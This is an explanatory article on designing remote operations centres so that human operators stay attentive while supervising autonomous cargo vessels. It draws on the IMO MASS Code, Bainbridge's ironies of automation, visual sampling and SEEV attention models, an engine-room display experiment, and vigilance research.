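# Designing control rooms that support operator attention in remote supervision of autonomous vessels

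## What a remote ship operator does and why attention is a problem

A remote operations centre (ROC) is a control room away from the ship from which people monitor or control one or more vessels. Older papers call it a shore control centre. Many of these vessels are maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), the term used by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, for ships with remotely controlled or autonomous functions. The operator supervises such a ship from the ROC and can intervene. For most of a voyage, the automation runs the ship while the operator watches. Safety then depends on the operator noticing the occasional event that the automation cannot handle and understanding it soon enough to act.

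### Three ships and one engineer ashore

Massterly, a joint venture of the shipping group Wilhelmsen and the equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime, runs a ROC in Horten, Norway, for three electric cargo ships. Yara Birkeland carries containers between a Yara factory at Herøya and the port of Brevik. Marit and Therese cross the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten for the grocery wholesaler ASKO. *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (Krogness, July 2026) reports that all three sail without a chief engineer on board. The chief engineer oversees them from the ROC. The navigators and captains are still on the ships, but the partners want approval to move the navigator ashore next, and then the captain.

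Massterly received approval to supervise one vessel from shore in July 2025 and two vessels per operator in October 2025, and it began a trial with three in February 2026, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. The work covers the power management system, the ballast water system and the deck machinery, according to MarineLink's *Kongsberg Maritime Gains Approval to Move Chief Engineer Role to Shore* (2024), which reported the plan's first approval. A chief engineer's job already involves a lot of monitoring, as Pål André Eriksen, who headed Kongsberg's remote and autonomous business, said in the company's announcement, but the number of ships has increased from one to three.

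That probably made the chief engineer the easiest officer to move ashore, since a navigator also has to look out of the window. The Horten operator can also ask people on board. RINA's *Shifting the chief engineer role from ship to shore* describes a trial plan in which a master and a navigator stay aboard each ship and keep in touch with the ROC by video and radio. Having one engineer supervise three ships therefore provides real experience of shared supervision, but only weak evidence about a navigator who watches three uncrewed ships.

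### The room and the range of work

The Horten centre has five operator workstations. Kongsberg's *Remote Operation Centre* (2022), a set of slides from the maker, shows such workstations connected through servers for computing and cybersecurity, then routers and telecom carriers, to matching equipment on the ship. The chief engineer's screens show alarms, camera feeds and general arrangement drawings, which are plans of the ship's decks and compartments. A navigator's desk also needs an electronic chart, a radar picture and the positions that other ships broadcast. Everything the operator sees on these screens has first passed through a sensor and a data link.

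The technical specification ISO/TS 23860 provides the shared vocabulary for autonomous ships, and *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions of ROC and MASS from it. The fullest current text on modes of operation is IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). Under the code, a mode depends on whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated, and on whether anyone is on board. The owner assigns modes function by function and may change them during a voyage. For example, a ship can steer itself across a fjord while an engineer ashore runs its ballast pumps, and then its crew can dock it.

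The operator's own work varies just as widely. In passive monitoring, the operator watches the automation and acts only if it fails or asks for help. In active monitoring, the operator also checks and approves things as the voyage goes on. Neurohr and colleagues describe a risk assessment tool from the European Maritime Safety Agency in which analysts class the ROC's supervision as active or passive, and judge its value as a safeguard partly by the operator's response time and workload. The operator is more involved when overriding the software, which means rejecting a decision it has made, and most involved when sending commands straight to the low-level control loops that move the ship's rudders and set its thrust. In Kongsberg's slides, that kind of direct control goes with high attention on a single vessel.

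One desk may have to serve both ends of this range within a minute. Krogness describes how the partners in the SEAMLESS research project plan to do this. In normal operation, the crew ashore sees only the most critical information, for several ships at once. When a ship meets a difficulty, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens into the full view that operators now have of Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed survey vessel. If several ships run into trouble together, another remote crew takes over responsibility. The partners demonstrated fleet supervision in the Oslofjord in late May 2026. The demonstration supports the claim that the arrangement can work, but Krogness gives no response times, so it gives little basis for estimating how often an operator would respond too late.

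### A quiet hour and an intervention

A hypothetical watch illustrates the job. Its tasks come from Massterly's list of ROC tasks: mission planning, monitoring, maintenance, exception handling and communication. A navigator works ashore with nobody aboard the ships, a stage the Horten operation has not reached.

At nine in the morning, the operator takes over three ships from a colleague. One is docked in Brevik and two are crossing the fjord. She reads the notes from the last watch and compares the wind forecast with each ship's limits. The summary screen shows all three ships as normal. For the next fifty minutes, she does not need to intervene. She follows a car ferry on the radar until it has passed safely, takes a call about a faulty pump, flicks through the camera feeds, and returns to the summary screen, which has not changed.

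At 9:52 an alert sounds for the ship Therese. A group of sailing dinghies has turned across its route, and the navigation system can no longer find a course that stays far enough from all of them. The operator's screens switch to the full set of displays for Therese. She now has to establish where the ship is heading, what the automation has already done (it has begun to slow the ship), which of the boats matter, and how long she has. She sees on the camera that the dinghies are racing and will round a buoy and go back the way they came. She orders the ship to hold position, and it is under way again six minutes after the alert. During those six minutes, either a colleague was watching the other two ships or nobody was.

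This was a handover, because the automation detected the problem and passed control to the operator. If she had seen the dinghies turn and stepped in before any alert, it would have been a takeover, which would have required far more attention from her over the preceding fifty minutes. If she had not responded, a well-designed ship would have entered a fallback state, which is a lower-risk state, such as holding position, for when the ship cannot continue as planned.

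### The master ashore

IMO adopted the MASS Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It is not mandatory, and states are to try it out before a binding version follows, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The Code covers cargo ships under the first chapter of SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, and their ROCs, where the flag state finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft or warships. SOLAS deals mainly with international voyages, so the Norwegian Maritime Authority's own decisions matter more for three ships on domestic routes.

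Under the Code, every ship has a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. Several masters may share a voyage, but only one may serve at a time. The master may sit in a ROC only if no one is on board the ship. Otherwise, the master should be on board too. The Norwegian partners' plan to move the navigator first and the captain last fits this rule.

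Under the Code's most important provisions on attention, operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the automation and have "ample time and sufficient information" to build situational awareness. The company should design watchkeeping duties to maintain "operational attentiveness". The Code sets no number of minutes or ships for any of these provisions. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Leite Neves da Luz sees the danger in what he calls a capability gap, where a master has the responsibility without the information, time or means to carry it out. His remedies are mostly legal and technical, but a master who has all the information on the screen and full authority to act may still not be paying attention.

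### Attention and situation awareness

Psychologists divide attention in several ways. Three kinds are enough to describe most of what goes wrong in a ROC.

- **Selective attention** is choosing one source of information over others. The operator in the example used it when she followed the ferry on the radar and left the cameras alone.
- **Divided attention** is sharing attention among several sources. She needed it to keep an eye on three ships while she talked about the pump.
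- **Sustained attention** is keeping attention up over time, as in the fifty minutes when the summary screen stayed the same.

These are working definitions, and a real lapse may fit more than one of them. An operator who misses the dinghies in the fiftieth minute may have been studying another ship, or may have been facing the right screen without taking anything in. The cause is worth identifying because a better display layout may fix the first problem without helping with the second.

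Attention is supposed to produce situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. IMO's definition in the Code has the same three parts. In the example, the operator saw the dinghies, recognised a race, and expected the boats to turn back. She could have failed at any of these steps. An operator who sees every boat but has never watched a dinghy race may well expect them to hold their course.

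The Code also uses "situational awareness" for the navigation system, which should monitor its surroundings and predict what will happen. This is easily confused with the operator's own awareness. The software may be tracking every boat in the fjord correctly while the operator knows about none of them, and her awareness is what matters once control passes to her.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

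*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic explanation of why this job is hard. It predates autonomous ships by decades and is about process plants and aircraft. Bainbridge argues that designers regard people as unreliable and therefore automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator to check that the automation works and take over when it does not, regardless of whether people are good at these tasks.

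Bainbridge cited laboratory research on vigilance and concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an alert operator cannot verify a computer's decisions as it makes them if engineers installed it because it weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

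Taking over is hard partly because skills fade without use. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again, and seldom-used knowledge is slower to come to mind. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that plant operators who controlled by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no such period, and because something is already wrong, the situation demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge also observed that the most successful automated systems, where people hardly ever need to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

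It follows almost directly from the job description that the operator of a partly automated ship is left with monitoring and rare failures. The half-hour limit is less certain because it is an empirical claim, and how well it applies at sea depends on how closely a ROC resembles a laboratory display. Bainbridge also made an exception for processes that can shut down simply and cheaply, which should do so automatically. The problem is with processes that someone has to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. A ship falls between the two, because in open water it can often stop and wait for the operator to catch up, but in a narrow channel with traffic astern, a stopped ship is a new hazard.

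Her point about skill largely applies to ships. She warned that the first people to monitor an automated plant are former manual operators, who rely on skills their successors will never acquire. Massterly's slides list a navigation or engineering licence and experience as requirements for ROC training, so today's operators already have seamanship. Under the Code, however, a flag state may accept remote operating experience as equivalent to sea service when an officer renews a certificate. An operator could then stay qualified for years without handling a ship from its own bridge.

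### What distance adds

Bainbridge's operators worked at the plant or in the cockpit, but an operator in Horten cannot walk to the engine room. When a machine on Yara Birkeland fails, the ROC sends out an engineer, as Kongsberg describes, and in the meantime the operator can only do what the link allows. Ocean Infinity, which operates uncrewed survey ships, writes from experience in MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that crews must plan recovery in advance and decide from integrated data instead of direct observation. The company has an interest in remote operation, so its description of the work as more demanding, not simpler, deserves some weight.

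Remote operators must also monitor the link to the ship. It has delays and limited capacity, so the Code provides for an order of priority among data when capacity drops. A frozen camera picture can look much like a calm sea, so operators need to know the state of the connection. They need to know which location has control at that moment too, since control may pass between the ship and several desks ashore. A crew on the bridge does not have to check either of these things, and learns a good deal from the ship's motion and sound without deliberate attention. Remote operators have lost those cues.

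Kenneth Vestly, the technician who stood the first three-ship shift in Horten, told Workboat365 that good tools help, but that talking with the crews on board is what makes the arrangement work. Without them, he said, it would be "quite lonely here". When the navigators and captains come ashore, those crews will no longer be on the ships to notice things the screens don't show.

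## How operators choose where to look, and what they miss

An operator ashore learns nearly everything about a ship through her eyes, and she sees fine detail only close to the point she is looking at, so while she reads one ship's radar, she cannot read another ship's engine temperatures. During a watch she makes thousands of choices about where to look next, mostly without thinking. Researchers have modelled these choices since the 1950s, starting with people who watched dials. The models help designers estimate how much attention each part of a desk will get, but they are much less reliable at predicting whether someone who looks at a reading will notice that it has changed.

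### Senders's sampling theory

John Senders, a human factors researcher, started from a theorem in signal processing. Suppose a pointer's movement contains no frequency above W cycles per second, which engineers call its bandwidth. The Nyquist–Shannon theorem states that separate readings are enough to reconstruct the whole movement, as long as there are at least 2W of them per second. Senders proposed that an ideal observer would look at each instrument at that rate:

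looks per second = 2W

For example, a pointer whose fastest swing takes ten seconds has a bandwidth of 0.1 Hz, so the ideal observer looks at it every five seconds. If she can also read the pointer's speed at each look, she only needs to look every ten seconds.

Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe how Senders tested this. Five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The bandwidths ran from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz. Senders filmed the students' eyes and analysed three minutes of film from each hour. Their glances rose with bandwidth almost along a straight line:

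glances per second = 0.05 + 2.44W (r = 0.98)

Here r is the correlation coefficient, which equals 1 when all the points lie exactly on a rising line. These trained observers looked slightly more often than the ideal. For the fastest dial, the line gives 1.6 glances per second, while the ideal is 1.3.

With six dials, the match was much worse. Five high-school students with at least ten hours of training watched dials that included two very slow ones, at 0.03 and 0.05 Hz. The line was just as straight (r = 0.99) but far flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61W. By that line, they looked at the slowest dial 0.20 times per second, more than three times the ideal rate, and at the fastest dial 0.47 times per second, about half the ideal rate. One explanation is that people forget where a slow pointer stood and go back to check. A correlation close to 1 shows that people look more at instruments that change faster,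 but not that they look often enough.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students and a modern eye tracker. The average glance rates correlated at 0.99 with Senders's, but the students caught only about half of the threshold crossings, 48% in their first video and 51% in their seventh. They caught 31% on the slowest dial and about 47% or more on each of the others, although they looked at the slowest dial more often than the theory requires. The scoring may explain part of that gap, because a key press counted only within half a second of the crossing, and it is hard to judge exactly when a slow pointer crosses a line.

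The eye tracker also showed that the timing of people's looks varied with what the pointers were doing. Students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45° away, and they were also more likely to look when the pointer was moving fast. Senders had already proposed models of "conditional sampling", in which the state of a dial affects when the observer looks at it again. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* illustrates these models with computer simulations.

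*Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) tested whether people use peripheral vision to tell which pointers are moving fast before looking at them. Thirty-three students watched the dials, half of the time through a window that followed their gaze and hid everything except the dial they were looking at. With the full view, the slope between bandwidth and glance rate was 0.47. With the window, it fell to 0.095, so the students hardly favoured the fast dials, and they caught 31.1% of the crossings instead of 46.8%. Much of what had looked like learned expectation was a response to movement in peripheral vision. However, the students had only minutes of practice, and people who watched the same dials for weeks might rely more on what they had learned.

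This is a problem for a ROC because most of what an operator monitors barely moves on the screen. A ship in open water moves slowly across the chart, and a rising exhaust temperature changes only the last digits of a number. Peripheral vision has little to detect in either case.

### The SEEV model

All of Senders's dials were equally important, which is never true in a ROC. Importance is also easy to confuse with rate of change. In an early study of 40 pilots landing aircraft, Fitts and colleagues treated how often the pilots looked at an instrument as a sign of its importance. The psychologist Neville Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked most often at the instruments that changed fastest.

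The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens developed a model that separates these influences. Its name, SEEV, stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates a human operator. They give the chance that a person looks at an area of interest (AOI) as a weighted sum:

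P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters describe the display or the situation, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects a person's gaze.

Salience (S) is how strongly something stands out, regardless of its importance. The NASA software scores it from 1, for a change without any increase in brightness, to 4, for flashing. Effort (EF) is the work needed to reach the information, and it is the only term that makes looking less likely. The software divides the angle between the current and new points of gaze by 90°, so a screen 45° away scores 0.5, and anything at 90° or more scores 1. Expectancy (EX) is how often something new appears in a place, which is essentially Senders's bandwidth.

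Value (V) is the importance of the tasks that a display serves. The software multiplies each task's importance by the display's relevance to it, then adds the results. In one example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and keeping speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The primary flight display has a value of only 0.08.

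This additive form describes how people actually look. A meaningless flashing light would not distract an ideal observer, and a turn of the head would not deter her. Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, therefore treat the version with only expectancy and value as the standard for "optimal" attention. *Integrating the HFACS Framework and Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping*, a paper about startled pilots, describes an expert version in which the two terms multiply. As a share of all looks, that gives:

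share of looks at one area = (EX × V for that area) ÷ (the sum of EX × V for all areas)

The choice between adding and multiplying matters most for a display that is important but never changes. The additive form predicts some looks because the display has value, while the multiplied form predicts none, because an ideal observer would learn nothing from it. By the same reasoning, the less often automation fails, the less an ideal observer checks it.

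### How well the model predicts

Wickens and Sebok compared the model's predictions with pilots' eye movements in a realistic simulator of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. The predicted and observed distributions of attention had a correlation of 0.85. In a simpler simulation, an extended version predicted how quickly and accurately pilots noticed changes in the flight mode indicators, with correlations above 0.95 across the test conditions.

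Grundgeiger and colleagues tested the expectancy–value version with 61 anaesthesiologists, who wore eye trackers while they put a simulated patient under general anaesthetic. Three specialists estimated the expectancy and value of four groups of objects, such as the patient and the monitoring equipment, in each of five phases. The predicted shares of looking time correlated at 0.78 with the observed averages, compared with 0.845 in an earlier study of the same procedure. In previous work with experts, adding effort, or effort and salience together, had not improved the fit.

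These are good results for such a simple model, but they concern where people look on average. Grundgeiger and colleagues also tested whether people whose gaze fitted the model better noticed more. The link was weak, with a correlation of 0.29 between fit over the whole procedure and an overall score for noticing events, and 0.26 between fit during the most demanding phase and noticing clinically important events. A specialist judged that 16 of the 61 participants had understood the patient's state, and their gaze fitted the model no better than the other participants' did.

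The model's inputs are also partly a matter of judgement. *Supervisors' Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy* points out that the results of SEEV-type models have varied a lot with researchers' choice of factors and calculation methods. A designer can reasonably use SEEV to compare two layouts for the same desk, but these correlations fall well short of supporting a prediction that an operator will notice a particular event.

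### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how the model works. An operator supervises one ship in traffic and two in open water, and also has a screen for written reports. Each ship and the screen get one score from 1 to 3 for how often something new appears there and another for how much it matters.

| Area | Expectancy | Value | Product | Share of looks | Share with Ship C behind a menu |
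|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship A, in traffic | 3 | 3 | 9 | 50% | 56% |
| Ship B, open water | 1 | 3 | 3 | 17% | 19% |
| Ship C, open water | 1 | 3 | 3 | 17% | 6% |
| Reporting screen | 3 | 1 | 3 | 17% | 19% |

The products add up to 18, so each quiet ship gets 3/18 of the looks, or 17%. The reporting screen gets the same share because new messages keep appearing on it, even though it matters far less than a ship.

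Now suppose the designer puts Ship C's display behind a menu, and the extra clicks count as an effort of 2. Nothing about the ship itself has changed, but its score falls from 3 to 1 and the total falls from 18 to 16. The operator now gives it one look in sixteen (about 6%) instead of one in six.

The calculation takes its effort term from the additive form, and the size of the drop depends entirely on the number chosen for effort. An effort of 1 would leave Ship C with 12%, and an effort of 3 would leave it with 0%. The earlier studies of anaesthesiologists suggest that experts may also make the effort when they think the information is worth it. But a menu also removes the ship from peripheral vision, as the moving window did with the dials, and the calculation doesn't account for this.

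### Missing what is in plain view

Operators can look in a sensible pattern and still miss things. Inattentional blindness is failing to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. Change blindness is failing to notice that something has changed, sometimes even after looking at it before and after the change. Attentional tunnelling is focusing on one source of information for too long and missing others as a result.

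The anaesthesia study gives evidence of inattentional blindness, or something very close to it, among experts. While the doctors were inserting a breathing tube, the patient's heart rate dropped from 74 to 51 beats per minute, and only 13 of the 61 doctors noticed. The senior doctors, with almost nine years' experience on average, scored no better on the clinical questions than juniors with just over one year. Both groups got about half the questions about the room right, such as whether a light had gone off. Most of these were yes-or-no questions, so guessing would produce roughly the same score. The researchers suspected that they had staged too many distractions, so they ran the scenario without the distractions for twelve more doctors, but the clinical scores were still low.

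Strictly, inattentional blindness requires the missed thing to be in view, and the eye tracking suggests that many of the doctors hardly looked at the monitor. They spent more than 90% of this phase looking at the patient and about 0.6% looking at the monitoring equipment. In the previous phase, the juniors had spent 34% of their time looking at the equipment and the seniors 23%. But the drop in heart rate was also audible, so they could have noticed it without looking away from the patient.

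By the standard of the expectancy–value model, these doctors were looking in the right place, since the model also put most of their attention on the patient. An operator steering one ship to its berth by remote control is in much the same position. She should be watching that ship, and she may miss a change on the other two because of it. Training her to scan better would not help much. Changes on the other ships have to be shown where she is already looking, or somebody else has to watch those ships.

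Tunnelling is harder to study because researchers have to decide how long is too long to attend to one thing. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) approached it through the events that pilots missed in 35 studies. The miss rate depended heavily on whether the pilot expected the event, where it appeared, and whether the pilot was using a highway-in-the-sky display, which draws the planned route as a path ahead of the aircraft. The display's effect is consistent with a compelling picture of the route holding the pilot's attention. N-SEEV, a version of SEEV that predicts noticing, includes how far an event is from the line of sight. Its predictions correlated with the results at 0.72, so it accounted for much of the variation but left a good deal unexplained.

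In a related analysis of 25 studies, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) argue that change blindness contributed to many aircraft accidents, in which pilots failed to notice unexpected events that did not stand out and were away from where they were looking. Many slow faults on a ship have the same features, and an experiment with marine engineers shows how easily people can miss them.

### The 2024 engine-room study

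*Advancing maritime technology* (2024), by Han, Islam and colleagues of the Australian Maritime College, describes an experiment with a task similar to the chief engineer's job in Horten. Sixteen marine engineers, who averaged about four years at sea, monitored a simulated engine room on two displays. Half were second engineers, and the rest were third or fourth engineers.

Both displays grouped readings around the questions an engineer needs to answer, such as whether the cylinders are getting enough cooling. In *Situation awareness information requirement for marine engine room monitoring*, Han had worked out what information an engineer ashore needs for nine kinds of machinery and twelve systems. The "show-everything" display kept every reading on the screen. The "click-to-open" display showed only the readings rated highly important in earlier research and put the rest in boxes that opened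 with a click. The researchers hoped that fewer, better-chosen readings would help engineers recognise a pattern faster.

Each engineer completed four trials of nine and a half minutes. Each trial included two faults, each lasting two minutes, and the engineers had to name any abnormal reading aloud. The researchers also paused the simulation and asked what the readings were and whether each system was working properly. Every fault affected at least one reading that was always visible on both displays, so nobody had to open a box to find it.

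In the two easier trials, the displays produced no significant difference in fault detection, speed or situation awareness. In the two harder trials, the engineers detected a worn cooling-water pump (p = 0.046) and a blocked turbocharger air filter (p = 0.020) more often with the show-everything display, and noticed both faster (p = 0.042 and p = 0.003). They also understood the state of the machinery better with it, and rated the click-to-open display as more demanding.

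Most of the engineers clicked on the boxes continually, and their attention stayed around the mouse cursor. Han and colleagues had expected them to open the boxes only occasionally, when the main readings left them unsure. The effort term in SEEV would predict that the engineers would neglect hidden readings that took effort to reach. Instead, reaching those readings took so much of their attention that they missed changes in the important readings, which were always visible. The researchers warn that a tool for reaching low-priority data can cause tunnelling and act as an extra task, and that it does the most harm when the main task is already difficult.

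The engineers' answers to questions during the pauses suggest how they missed the changes. In one trial, the cooling-water pressure fell from 2.1 to 1.5 bar, and the engineers had to choose the current pressure from four values. The researchers took an answer of 2.1 as a failure to compare the old value with the new one, and an answer of 1.8 or 2.2 as a failure to take in the original value properly. In the easier trials, failures to compare were more common with the click-to-open display, and failures to take in the value were more common with the show-everything display. In the harder trials, some engineers gave the correct new value but did not recognise it as a change, and still reported that the system was fine.

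In the harder trials, participants also had significantly more change blindness with the click-to-open display, according to the paper. However, it gives a test statistic of Z = −0.064 with a p-value of 0.015, and these cannot both be right. Of the detection results, only the faster response to the blocked filter would stay significant after a standard correction for testing four faults separately. The study had few participants, who worked over Zoom on 14-inch displays and watched just one engine room, with a fault every few minutes. The simulated engine did not always behave as they expected. The warning about clicking is plausible and worth acting on, but one small experiment cannot show how large the effect would be in a ROC.

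### Design rules

None of these experiments took place in a working ROC. The comparison of the two engine-room displays comes closest to a test in that setting, and it supports one rule about clutter. The other rules are inferred from studies of dials, cockpits and operating theatres.

Readings that answer the same question should be grouped together so that the operator does not have to collect them from different places. Both engine-room displays followed this rule, so the experiment could not show whether grouping helps. A reading may also have to appear more than once, because it can help to answer several questions. With several ships, information can be grouped by ship or by type. Putting all the radar pictures together makes the ships easier to compare, but probably also easier to mix up. Han and colleagues raise this danger of carrying information over from one ship to another. Grouping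 by ship, with the ship's name always in view, seems the safer choice until someone tests it.

Sources that change often should be close together and near the centre. Eisma and colleagues quote this advice from Wickens and McCarley, and the dial experiments support it. In the 2018 study, the slope between bandwidth and glance rate was 1.00 when the fastest dials were in the middle and 0.44 when they were in the corners. The gain in detection was small, from 48% to 53% of crossings. The rule is hard to apply in a ROC because a ship that is busy now may be in open water in an hour. Moving the ships around the screen would keep the busy one in the centre, but the operator would lose the benefit of knowing where on the screen to find each ship. A reasonable compromise is to give every ship a fixed place and open a larger view of the busy one in the centre. The SEAMLESS partners already plan to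 rearrange the screens when a ship is in difficulty. The heart-rate result suggests that a few critical readings from the other ships should stay beside the enlarged view.

The display should show what has changed, so that the operator does not have to remember the old value. It could print the previous value beside the new one ("1.5 bar, was 2.1") or draw a short trend line, and mark the reading until the operator acknowledges it. Han and colleagues recommend making changes salient where operators have to use a tool to reach information, but neither of their displays had such markers, so this remains untested. The markers also need a threshold, because marking every small fluctuation would make unimportant changes salient, contrary to Wickens and McCarley's advice to "correlate salience with value". Movement and flashing are especially good at drawing the eye, so designers should reserve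 them for important information.

Low-priority readings should be small and plain, but still visible. The engine-room experiment supports this, since the engineers did better in the harder trials when nothing was hidden. Nine of the sixteen also said the amount of information was about right, and only one complained of overload. If a reading has to go behind a click, the main screen should change when the reading does, so that the operator doesn't need to keep opening it to check. The result does not justify showing everything from three ships at once, because the engineers had one engine room on one small screen, and the dial experiments suggest that people look less often at fast-changing instruments when there are more instruments to watch. For several ships, designers will have to leave something out, and they have little evidence about how much an operator can handle.

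## Why detection falls during a long quiet watch

A good layout helps only if the operator is still paying attention, which is hard when almost nothing happens. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or the slowing of responses, as a monitoring task goes on. Researchers began to study it during the Second World War because British airborne radar observers were missing German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The observers were extensively trained and had good reason to try, but they missed more blips on their screens the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter about tank crews.

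### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar with a device like a clock. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face in equal steps, one per second, and the participant had to report each time it skipped a step. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than one movement in a hundred was a signal.

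Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours, but the break restored it completely.

Two more groups had something else to attend to during a two-hour watch. One group waited for instructions by telephone. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but detection rose sharply after they received a message at the one-hour mark encouraging them to try harder. The other group also watched a board on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point, but this made no difference.

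The telephone message may have worked by encouraging people or by interrupting them, and the danger-zone result favours interruption. Klein and Feltmate (2025) interpret Mackworth's work the same way in *The vigilance decrement*. They report that a telephone call, a break or feedback on performance reduced the decrement, while urging people to be attentive did not. Telling an operator ashore that a stretch of water is dangerous therefore does little to prevent the decrement.

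Other laboratories found similar declines. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three curves from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from nearly 85% to about 75% in one, and from roughly 70% to just over 50% in the other two. In 1974, Teichner found that the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it came in the first 15. *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement* reports that detection and response times both worsened from each ten-minute period to the next during an unbroken 30-minute visual task.

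### Signals, events and persistence

Vigilance researchers distinguish signals, which the observer must report, from events, which are everything the observer must check. On Mackworth's clock, every movement was an event and every skip was a signal. People detect a larger share of signals, and respond faster, when signals are frequent. They detect a smaller share when events are frequent, and detection tends to fall more steeply during the watch, even if the proportion of events that are signals stays the same. Events at irregular intervals are harder to monitor because the observer cannot rest between them.

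A quiet ship produces few signals, which makes detection worse, but probably also few events, which makes it better. The operator also has longer to notice an overheating bearing, which stays hot, than a skipped step of the clock, which is over in a second. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time for signals that stay in view. An operator may therefore be more likely to notice a fault late than to miss it, but a late response to a steering failure in a narrow channel may be no better than none.

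### Missing a signal or declining to report it

An operator who fails to report a small boat on the radar may have been unable to tell it from the clutter, or she may have seen a doubtful echo and decided not to report it. Signal detection theory separates these two failures by using the hit rate, which is the share of signals that the operator reports, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-signals that she reports as signals.

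The theory assumes that signals and non-signals both produce varying amounts of evidence, which form two overlapping bell curves. The observer reports anything that exceeds a cutoff. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two curves, and the response criterion (c) is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

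The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to report.

Suppose an operator starts her watch with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and an hour later the rates are 0.75 and 0.04. Her sensitivity has fallen only from 2.56 to 2.43, but her criterion has risen from 0 to 0.54, which means she has mainly become less willing to report. If only her criterion had changed, her hit rate would still have fallen to 0.77, so the loss of sensitivity explains only about two of the fifteen percentage points.

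The same hit rate can have quite different causes, as these invented figures show:

| Operator's state | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Less willing to report | 0.75 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 0.54 |
| Less able to tell signals from clutter | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Not attending for a sixth of the time | 0.75 | 0.083 | 2.06 | 0.35 |

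The inattentive operator loses a sixth of her hits and a sixth of her false alarms. The formulas then give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither changed while she was paying attention. A clearer radar picture would help an operator who cannot separate boats from clutter, but not one who is thinking about something else.

### The dispute over sensitivity

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether the decrement comes from a stricter criterion for reporting signals or a loss of sensitivity to them. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell even when people knew how the signals were distributed and had to choose between alternatives, which removes the criterion's effect on the result. By 1977, John Swets had concluded from several dozen studies that the criterion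 nearly always became stricter, while sensitivity fell only in some experiments, by about 20%.

Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that whether sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events, falls during a watch depends on whether the task relies on memory. In one of his tasks, people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each burst contained all the information they needed. In another, every event was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Each task was run at 15 and 30 events per minute. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but sensitivity fell only when people listened for the louder tone at the faster rate.

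An operator who has to recall the cooling-water pressure from ten minutes ago is doing a memory task of this kind. Showing the old value beside the new one would remove the memory load, so Parasuraman's result gives some support to that design rule. However, readings on a quiet ship seldom change 30 times per minute, and Parasuraman found no loss of sensitivity at the slower rate. Klein and Feltmate also doubt that memory is the cause, and suggest that people may get used to a repeated sound when the signal closely resembles it.

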